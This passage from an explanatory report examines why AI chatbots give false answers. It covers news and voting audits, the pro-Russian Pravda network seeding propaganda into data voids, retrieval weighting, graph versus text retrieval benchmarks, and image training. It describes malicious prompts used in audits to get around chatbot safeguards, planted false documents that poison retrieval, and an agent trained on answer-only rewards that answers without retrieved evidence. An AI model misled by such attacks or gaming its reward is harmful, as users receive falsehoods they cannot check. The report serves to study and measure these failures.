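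Repetition on this scale can explain only part of the rise, since most bad references in the first answer did not return. A wrong statement can also mislead the model without its citation reappearing, and the follow-up questions may have asked for more obscure details. In programming, the rate fell as the conversation went on, and Fan and colleagues noticed that users' requests typically narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. This suggests that changes in the questions are part of the explanation.

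## Whether the sources can be trusted

A model that accurately repeats what its source says also repeats the source's mistakes. In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

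Several organisations audit chatbots for false and outdated claims. Most record that an answer was wrong without establishing why, so the error may come from a retrieved page, the training text or the model's own invention. The error rates they report are best read as upper limits on how often bad pages cause wrong answers.

### False claims in the news

In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began writing a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article, graded the answers, and asked again afterwards. Their analysis, published in August, lists 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, but corrected themselves once the article was online. For five of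 the 33 claims, at least one model repeated the same mistake after publication. The other error after publication was new. Grok withdrew a remark it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked in total, so its count cannot be converted into an error rate. Its test was also slightly unusual, because 27 of the 33 claims were about pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the files themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the model could presumably find the published corrections.

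NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests the leading chatbots on ten false claims at a time. Its analysts word each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Testing 11 chatbots this way produces 330 answers. In January 2026 the chatbots repeated the false claim more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

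NewsGuard's most widely reported finding is that chatbots' false information rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025 (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). Over the same period, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The table adds the two audits before the last one, from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

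| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, chatbots became more likely to repeat a falsehood and more likely to correct it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both changes to developers, who gave chatbots access to the web and had them answer more prompts. The jump from 20% to 35% in a single month probably reflects the choice of claims more than a change in the chatbots, since each claim accounts for a tenth of the result. Because a third of the prompts are malicious, the rates probably overstate what a sincere user would see.

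The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger test of news answers and published it in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* slightly overstates the result when it reports that around 45% of the answers contained errors. The 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, which include outdated facts. For example, some assistants named Francis as pope weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him.

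### Rules that have changed

An outdated page is harder to spot than a fake one, because it was right when someone wrote it and may still be on an official site. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark it launched in October 2026, looked for this problem among others. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support. They graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

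Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole of the UK where its four nations have different rules. A chatbot can make this mistake even when the page it reads is accurate. For instance, England charges for prescriptions and Scotland doesn't, so a correct page about England could mislead a patient in Glasgow.

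American voting rules vary even more, by state and often by county. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, gives the rates for three chatbots as one answer in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared that interface with the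 website and found similar results.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, does more to explain such errors. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models with web search 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. They had compiled reference answers from official sites and news reports on recent lawsuits. A language model compared each response with the reference answer, and then seven analysts graded the response.

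In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, mostly because more answers left something out. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61% and 38%.

Arizona shows how a poor supply of pages can lead to wrong answers. Five of the six models gave voters five business days after the election to resolve a signature that officials could not verify, but a temporary law had changed this to five calendar days. For the 3 November election, that moved the deadline from 10 November to 8 November, so a voter who trusted the answer could have been two days late. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona answers right, and the scores were fairly close together. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current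 information was hard to find. In Ohio, where scores ranged from 30% to 83%, the right pages were presumably available, but some models used them poorly.

Even so, answering without looking anything up was worse. Only about a third of the responses that cited no source were complete.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much higher figure from Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. This does not necessarily contradict the other two studies, because even a single slip in a long answer counted, and the questions came from a broad test of news topics, not only from voters' practical concerns.

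### The Pravda network

The errors described so far were mostly accidents, but some researchers worry that governments also publish falsehoods for chatbots to pick up. Lawfare argues that state-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate real news organisations, and that chatbots absorb and repeat what they find. Most of the argument is about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that publish enormous numbers of articles and seem to have few human readers. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) describes the network as designed to infect AI models.

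NewsGuard's main evidence is an audit from March 2025. Its analysts took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in the three usual wordings. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. In May they failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, a figure that includes non-answers. A 2024 audit of a different set of Russian-linked sites produced a similar result. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes how NewsGuard built that audit's prompts from 19 narratives it had already debunked. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that 152 of 570 answers repeated the falsehood outright and another 29 did so with a disclaimer, or 32% in all.

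*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on examples from NewsGuard's report and on new questions of their own. Some were about widely discussed falsehoods, such as the claim that the United States runs bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine, and others were very specific, such as whether NATO had a facility in a particular Ukrainian town. Only 5% of the answers repeated a falsehood. About 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while treating its claims as doubtful.

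The network's sites turned up mainly in answers about subjects on which mainstream outlets had published little, which researchers call data voids. If the network had influenced the models generally, its sites should have turned up in answers to both kinds of question. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network for lack of better sources, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. Their test was small and could not rule out an influence on models trained later.

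Differences in the questions alone could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. If chatbots repeated falsehoods in 40% of their answers about data voids and 2% of the rest, the same chatbots would repeat them in about 32% of answers on a test with four-fifths of its questions in voids, and about 6% on a test with one-tenth. NewsGuard chose claims because the network had spread them, and a third of its prompts asked chatbots to produce the falsehood deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues mixed obscure subjects with familiar ones. Neither set of questions shows how often an ordinary user meets the problem.

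A more recent experiment, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), falls between them. NewsGuard supplied 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran or their supporters. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, but no malicious ones, and put all 30 to six chatbots in July 2026. NPR graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact checks. About three-quarters debunked the claim, which required challenging it at the start, analysing it accurately and reaching the right conclusion. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links.

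Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has also found that AI tools give more false information where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This suggests that the two sides disagree less about what happens than about how to describe it. A propagandist can fill a void on purpose, and a chatbot that searches there will then find the propaganda whether or not anyone has influenced its training. The disagreement still matters for choosing a remedy, because if voids are the problem, publishing an accurate page may help more than hunting for planted ones.

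### Choosing and weighing the pages

The strictest remedy is to let the model search only approved sites. This would have kept out the Pravda network and the fake articles about King Charles. The chatbots search more widely. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

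There is little evidence that citing more official sources makes answers more accurate. The two best models in de la Fuente and colleagues' study were GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini's, which also included civil society and commercial sites such as Ballotpedia. Official sites have outdated pages too, and the researchers advise election offices to look for old documents that are still online.

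Restricting a chatbot to approved sites works badly for questions that those sites do not cover. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish. A chatbot found and summarised it, which a list of approved English-language sites would have prevented. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports substantial differences between regions when researchers asked six chatbots about fresh news. A short list of approved sites might widen those differences.

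Ranking by reliability is gentler, because it leaves every page in the index. A developer could multiply each passage's weight in Lewis and colleagues' formula by a reliability score *r*(*z*) and rescale:

new weight of *z* = p(*z* | *x*) · *r*(*z*) ÷ Σ p(*z*′ | *x*) · *r*(*z*′)

In the Alder County example, when the brochure matched the question best, it had a weight of 0.665, against 0.245 for the statistics office and 0.090 for the news item. The answer 2.9% beat 5.2% by 0.61 to 0.26. If the brochure is given a reliability of 0.2, the office 0.9 and the news item 0.5, the weights become 0.33, 0.55 and 0.11, and 5.2% wins by about 0.53 to 0.32.

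Weighting pages by reliability fails in a data void. If every page on a subject has a reliability of 0.2, the factor cancels out and the weights do not change. The software would need to ignore pages below a minimum score, and the model would have to decline to answer if none were left. Ranking can also push down a correct page on a small or new site.

Another approach is to show the user that sources disagree. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The reader still sees the claim but has a reason to doubt it. Meta AI did worse with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph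 that it could find no official confirmation. Wack doubts that a warning so far down helps much.

Showing disagreement loses no coverage, but it leaves some of the work to the reader and can make a settled question look open. If dozens of property websites have copied the 2.9%, counting sources would favour the brochure. But where rules vary by place, the different answers are all correct, and Full Fact found that they were not being listed.

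Curated databases have produced the largest measured gain. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to judge political claims, and gave them relevant summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a measure called macro F1. For each possible verdict, such as "false" or "half true",

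F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the model's uses of that verdict that were right, and *R* is the share of claims deserving the verdict that received it. Macro F1 is the average over all the verdicts, so a model cannot score well by choosing the commonest one every time.

The experiment shows how well models can use a good source, but PolitiFact had already judged the claims, so the models could largely look up the answers. The database can't help with a new claim until a fact-checker has assessed it, and most of the errors in Full Fact's trial occurred in that interval.

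For elections, a nonprofit called Democracy Works collects voting rules in a standard format and supplies them to AI products. Its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* says that staff verify the data through their contacts in election offices. Anthropic and OpenAI have both partnered with the nonprofit. Like Data Commons, such arrangements are limited by their coverage. De la Fuente and colleagues note that they concentrate on major national elections, which leaves gaps for primaries and local contests.

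### Who decides what is verified

Courts can change the voting rules a state has made. Pennsylvania required voters to date the envelope of a mail ballot, but in 2025 a federal appeals court held that a missing or wrong date alone cannot disqualify the ballot. All six models gave the old rule in at least one language. Whoever maintains a database of such rules has to follow court rulings as well as the state's website, and decide what to enter while an appeal is pending.

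It is harder to decide which sources to trust on political claims. Estonia's government sponsors a language institute that ranks dozens of models by their resistance to propaganda. According to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), a model does well if it avoids taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. Many people would trust an Estonian institute on that subject, but any government could use the same method to mark down models that repeat its critics. Preferring official sources also works badly where the state controls the press. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom.

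Volunteers decide what goes into Wikipedia and Wikidata, and in principle they must cite published sources. The best-known measurement of Wikipedia's accuracy dates from 2005, when *Nature* sent experts pairs of articles on 42 scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. The experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article against three. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. *Britannica* disputed the method, and Wikipedia has changed a great deal since.

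Bias is harder to measure. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), by Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School, compared nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and *Britannica* articles on American politics. It counted phrases that one party in Congress used more often than the other, and found that Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats than *Britannica* did. The difference was smaller in articles that editors had revised heavily. This supports the idea that many editors correct one another, but it also implies that a model should rely less on an obscure article than on a popular one. The phrases measure slant in wording, and a slanted article may still be accurate.

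*Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) identified more than 100,000 acts of vandalism among 24 million manual edits to Wikidata, or about 0.4%. This rate is low, but the method relied on editors having noticed and reversed the damage, so it could not count honest mistakes or errors that nobody caught. Missing entries may matter more than errors. Only about a fifth of the biographies in English Wikipedia are of women, partly because the books and newspapers that editors cite covered women less. Wikidata takes many of its entries from Wikipedia, so a query for a country's chemists can omit many of the women even if every name it returns is correct.

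## Whether a graph works better than plain text

Turning documents into a graph does not reliably make a model's answers more accurate than searching the documents directly. Plain text usually does as well or better on questions about a single fact, while graphs help with some questions that require combining several facts. Most of the comparisons use graphs that a language model extracted from text, so they are weaker evidence about curated graphs such as Wikidata.

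### The same documents searched both ways

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, ran one of the most careful comparisons. They split each set of documents into passages of about 256 tokens, used GPT-4o-mini to extract graphs from them, and retrieved ten items per question with each method. Within each test, a single model wrote the answers for every method. In most tests, this was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024.

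One method gave the model only triples, and another added the text the triples came from. The researchers also tested Microsoft's GraphRAG, with both its local and global searches, and HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph to choose passages but gives the model the original text.

Short answers were scored with the F1 formula from the PolitiFact experiment, applied to words. *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and *R* is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Manuel Blum" and the model answers "Manuel Blum of Venezuela", *P* is 0.5, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.67. A wrong answer can also earn credit. For example, "May 1998" scores 0.5 when the reference is "May 1989", so an average of 64.8 does not mean 64.8% of the answers were right.

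| What the model received | Single-fact questions (Natural Questions) | Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from vector search | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| Triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 |
| Microsoft's local search | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| Microsoft's global search | 54.5 | 45.2 |
| Passages chosen with a graph (HippoRAG 2) | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Triples did badly largely because the extraction left out many of the answers. Only about 66% of the people, places and things that answered the questions were in the graph, so even a perfect search would have missed about a third of them. On the single-fact questions, the retrieved passages contained the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the retrieved triples.

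The table may also overstate how much retrieval helps. Microsoft's local search scored 63.0 on single-fact questions, although the answer appeared word for word in its results for only 42.2% of them. Some results may have contained the answer in different words, but the model presumably also answered some questions from memory.

### More text or better structure?

The best graph method led by three points on HotpotQA. Han and colleagues found a similar lead on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that require combining several news articles. Some of the questions can't be answered from the articles, and the correct response to those is that there is not enough information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

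| Method | Inference | Comparison | Order in time | Not enough information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from vector search | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| Microsoft's local search | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| Microsoft's global search | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 | 70.3 |

Each method retrieved ten items, but Microsoft's local search returned more text because its items came with descriptions, relationships and summaries. The model received 9,770 tokens on average from that search and 3,631 from the plain one. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test with more passages, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The plain-text score rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, close to the graph's 71.2%.

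So the extra text accounts for nearly all of the graph's overall lead in that test. Han and colleagues stress that some differences remained, and they are right about questions on the order of events, where the graph still led by 49.1% to 43.7%. But the graph led by less than a point on comparison questions and trailed by four points on inference questions.

The two approaches also fail on different questions. With the smaller model, 13.6% of MultiHop-RAG's questions were answered correctly only by Microsoft's local search, and 11.6% only by plain text. Giving the larger model the results of both searches improved on the better single search by 6.4%, though some of that gain may again come from the extra text.

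### Questions the documents cannot answer

For fabrication, overall accuracy matters less than whether the model recognises questions the articles cannot answer. It recognised 96% of these with plain text but only 19% with Microsoft's global search. The global search supplies summaries of whole groups of related entries, which probably contain something close enough to an answer to mislead a small model. Triples alone did best, at 98.7%, but with them the model got only 41.2% of all the questions right, so it seems to have declined to answer partly because it had so little information.

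A better graph made this problem worse. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini, the 70-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy with local search rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but its success at recognising unanswerable questions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. Such questions make up only about an eighth of the set, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this decline.

*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each question had its own graph, built from five retrieved documents. When an answer required several documents, the best graph version raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 82% to 88%. But when the documents lacked the answer, three of the four graph versions led to fewer refusals than plain text. With Microsoft's standard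 instructions, GPT-4o-mini declined to answer 12.7% of the time. The highest rate, 42.7%, came from a version with instructions to use only the documents and to decline if they were insufficient.

False documents did even more damage. GPT-4o-mini could answer 96% of one set of questions correctly from memory. When it was given documents with planted errors, its accuracy fell to 71% with plain text and to 11% with a graph of the same documents and similar instructions. The best graph version reached 35%. Graphs may have done worse because a triple keeps a false claim but drops the surrounding text that might make a reader doubt it.

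### Which tasks gain

In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks are too simple to show what graphs can do. Their own benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, has 4,076 questions about cancer treatment guidelines and little-known novels from before the 20th century. The tasks range from looking up a fact to retelling a scene as a newspaper article.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The score for each answer is 75% an F1 for its factual statements and 25% its similarity in meaning to the reference answer. These are some of the results:

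| Task | Plain text | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft's local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels: look up a fact | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| Novels: combine facts | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| Novels: summarise | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| Novels: write creatively | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| Medicine: look up a fact | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Medicine: combine facts | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Medicine: summarise | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
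| Medicine: write creatively | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

The graphs helped most with novels, where the facts about a character may be hundreds of pages apart. On the medical guidelines, Microsoft's local search did worse than plain text on every task, so the choice of graph method matters at least as much as the choice between a graph and text.

The way Xiang and colleagues wrote the questions probably favours graphs. They had GPT-4.1 extract a graph from each collection, then built the harder questions from chains of linked triples. A method that follows such links has an advantage on these questions that it might not have on questions from actual readers.

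It is unclear whether stronger models would need graphs less. On the medical questions, larger models gained more from the graph. HippoRAG 2's average lead over plain text grew from about one point with a 3-billion-parameter model to almost five with a 14-billion-parameter one. But all of these models are far weaker than current ones, and a more capable model might connect scattered passages by itself.

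Microsoft designed GraphRAG to summarize whole collections of documents. Edge and colleagues originally evaluated it by having a language model compare pairs of answers, but Han and colleagues found that such a judge can be very sensitive to the order of the answers. On one set of meeting transcripts, GPT-4o rated the summary from GraphRAG's local search more comprehensive than the one from plain text 97% of the time when the local search's summary came first, and 12% of the time when it came second. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4o's ratings favored the global search's summaries for diversity 91% of the time, but plain text's for comprehensiveness 71% of the time. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order and rated the global search's summaries more diverse only 57% of the time.

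### The cost of building and using a graph

Plain search needs only an embedding for each passage, while extracting a graph requires a language model to read every passage and write out what it finds. When Xiang and colleagues indexed a single book of about 56,000 tokens, Microsoft's method processed 654,673 tokens, almost 12 for every token in the book, and HippoRAG 2 processed 329,993. Han and colleagues needed a little over two minutes to build the plain index for MultiHop-RAG's articles, 93 minutes for Microsoft's graph and 128 minutes for the graph of triples.

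If the documents never change, a company pays for extraction once and spreads the cost over all the questions. If they change every day, it has to keep extracting, which weakens the argument that graphs are easy to update.

Using a graph can also take more tokens per question. In GraphRAG-Bench, plain text needed about 900 tokens per prompt and HippoRAG 2 about 1,000, but Microsoft's local search needed almost 39,000. Xiang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the global search, with about 331,000 tokens in a table and up to 40,000 in the text, though even the lower figure is about 45 times what plain text needed.

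Retrieval time depends on the method. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which graph retrieval took 2.3 times as long as plain search on average. In Han and colleagues' test, retrieving triples took more than eight times as long as plain search, partly because a language model had to expand the names in each question. Microsoft's method was faster than plain search once its graph existed.

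### Agents that search the files themselves

In most of the comparisons so far, the system searched once per question. A search agent can follow a connection between two documents without a graph, because it can search again after reading the first. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) tested whether this makes graphs unnecessary. Repeated search greatly improved plain-text retrieval and narrowed the gap with graphs, especially for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Graphs kept an advantage on complex multi-step questions, and agents searched more consistently when they used them.

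Other work suggests that agents may not even need vector search. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) gave agents grep, a program that finds exact strings of text in files. On 116 questions about long chat histories, grep generally led to more accurate answers than vector search. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained an agent to search raw text, and it did best on five of eight benchmarks. Its gains were largest on multi-step questions, where graphs usually have the advantage, but neither paper tested graphs.

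The software that runs the agent can matter more than what it searches. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested three programs that let a model explore files, using the same model, documents and 150 questions for each. They scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9, while a single keyword search scored 82.1. The best agent's lead over keyword search is about six questions, which could easily be chance.

Giving an agent tools to explore a graph also had uneven effects. Compared with a single search, it raised the scores of the graph method LightRAG by 22 to 30 points but changed those of Microsoft's GraphRAG by −6.7 to +0.4 points. A test of one graph method with one agent is therefore weak evidence about graphs in general.

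### What these tests leave out about curated graphs

People who favour curated graphs can reasonably object to most of this evidence. A graph extracted from news articles can contain only the information in those articles, minus whatever the extraction missed. Comparing it with those articles does not test the main advantages of Wikidata and Data Commons, which are sourced entries and queries that return every match.

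*Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference* (Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch, 2025) is a review of research closer to this case. Wagner and colleagues searched three academic databases and chose nine studies for detailed analysis, most of which used public graphs such as Wikidata or its discontinued predecessor Freebase. Reported gains were as high as 320%, and they conclude that graphs reduce the likelihood of hallucination.

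Eight of the nine studies report the accuracy of answers, and the ninth reports how well a system predicted what would happen to hospital patients. None reports a hallucination rate. As with document search, accuracy can rise while wrong answers also become more common.

The size of the gains is also misleading, because the studies mostly compared a model that had a graph with the same model answering from memory. The 320% improvement was a rise from about 24% to 99% on questions written for a particular graph, so the graph contained the answers by design. The comparison shows that looking up an answer helps, but a good text search might have helped as much. The weakest result, 34.3% of answers correct, came from a graph that software had built from a car manual. Its creators blamed complicated questions, abbreviations and near-identical passages about different car models.

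Wagner and colleagues think the studies made too little use of what graphs can do. Most of the systems followed a few links from a starting entry or matched entries by similarity, and none used a graph built on formal logic. The reviewers would like models to write queries in a formal language, such as SPARQL, and leave the reasoning to software that applies the graph's rules.

In 2023, Juan Sequeda and colleagues at data.world, a company that sold a data catalogue built on a knowledge graph, ran an early test of formal queries. They asked GPT-4 questions about a database laid out like an insurer's. It answered 16% correctly when it wrote SQL queries to the database, and 54% when it wrote queries to a graph version of the same data. In 2024, Dean Allemang and Sequeda added a program that checked each query against the graph's definitions and sent mistakes back to the model for repair. That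 raised accuracy to 72%, with another 8% of questions ending in "I don't know" and 20% in errors.

This study offers better evidence about false answers than most of those reviewed, because it separates errors from abstentions. But it compares a graph with a database, not with text. The graph also came with definitions of the insurer's terms, and giving the model the same definitions alongside the SQL tables might have achieved some of the gain.

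*HG-RAG* (Yadav, 2026) more directly compared following a ready-made graph's links with vector search over the same facts as text. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about invented planets, countries and cities. With about 800 entries in the graph, following links scored 1.86 out of 2 for accuracy and vector search scored 0.02.

That gap is weak evidence of how the systems would compare in ordinary use. Vector search failed completely even on simple questions, such as what a city exports, where a keyword search would probably have found the city's name. When the graph system matched a name to the wrong kind of entry, it could fall back on the correct starting point, which no real user would supply. The graph system also invented names at least as often as the text system.

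### Missing facts and missing evidence

Real graphs have gaps, but benchmarks usually include only questions that the graph can answer. In *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), Yao Xu and colleagues removed some of the triples that each question needed. Their system had the language model write the missing triples from its own knowledge as it explored the graph. This can make a question answerable again, but the new triples are unchecked and have no source, so the user gets looked-up facts mixed with possible fabrications.

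Even when the graph is complete, a model can fill gaps in what it retrieves from memory. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents that search Wikidata retrieve the evidence for their answers. On one set of multi-step questions, the Plan-on-Graph agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, got 39.3% right, but the correct answer appeared in its search results for only 35.7%. So for at least 3.6% of the questions, or about one in eleven of its correct answers, it had not got the answer from the graph.

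Some benchmarks barely require a graph. On a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, GPT-4o-mini's first answer was right 68.1% of the time from memory alone and 72.8% of the time when an agent let it explore Wikidata. The graph helped much more on multi-step questions, where accuracy rose from 16.5% to 42.4%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the missing evidence to training that rewards agents for the right answer, however they reached it. They created questions by starting with a simple one and replacing a name in it with a description that the agent has to look up. Because they built each question from known triples, they could also reward the agent for the share of those triples it retrieved:

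coverage = supporting triples retrieved ÷ all supporting triples.

Each triple counts toward the reward only once. When the researchers rewarded every retrieval instead, the share of queries that fetched a triple the agent already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%.

The reward for evidence raised coverage on the multi-step questions from 51.4% to 58.6%, and correct answers from 47.0% to 50.5%. This suggests that an agent does not have to give up accuracy to show its evidence. But the agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, still failed to retrieve about 41% of the supporting triples. It may have found another valid route to the answer in some cases, but in the rest a user who followed its links would find only part of the evidence.

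## Whether learning from images makes a model more accurate

Training on images seems to make little difference to how well a model answers questions in text. Most of the controlled comparisons measure what a model knows about words or shapes, not how often it makes false factual claims. Images also introduce a new kind of error, in which a model can describe things that are not in the picture, or a picture that nobody supplied.

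### What text teaches about the visible world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reproduced the finding that text-only models can arrange colours much as people perceive them, and obtained roughly the same arrangement from photographs. For the photographs, they measured how much more often two colours appear near each other than chance would predict:

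ln [ P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) · P(*b*)) ]

Suppose red makes up 10% of the pixels in a set of photographs and orange 5%. By chance, 0.5% of neighbouring pairs would be red followed by orange. If the actual share is 2%, the formula gives ln 4, or about 1.39, and the two colours end up close together. Descriptions of sunsets and autumn leaves presumably bring the words "red" and "orange" together in a similar way.

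Models can also learn something about space from text alone. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which text-only models could generalise directions such as "left" and "right" and use them to reason about navigation.

Huh and colleagues claim much more broadly that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they used an image model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. An image scores 0.2 if two of those ten captions belong to the ten similar images, and the scores are averaged over all the images. Better language models had higher average scores, but the highest was only 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01.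 Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement.

Huh and colleagues suggest that, if the claim is right, larger models should hallucinate less, as long as their training data are varied and lose little information about the world.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement between image and language models mostly disappears when they have more items to choose from. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a photo of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two image models, or two language models, still agreed fairly well in the larger collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62.

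The agreement did not shrink when Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists in proportion to the collection, to 1% of all items. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but order the items within them differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions is not the whole explanation.

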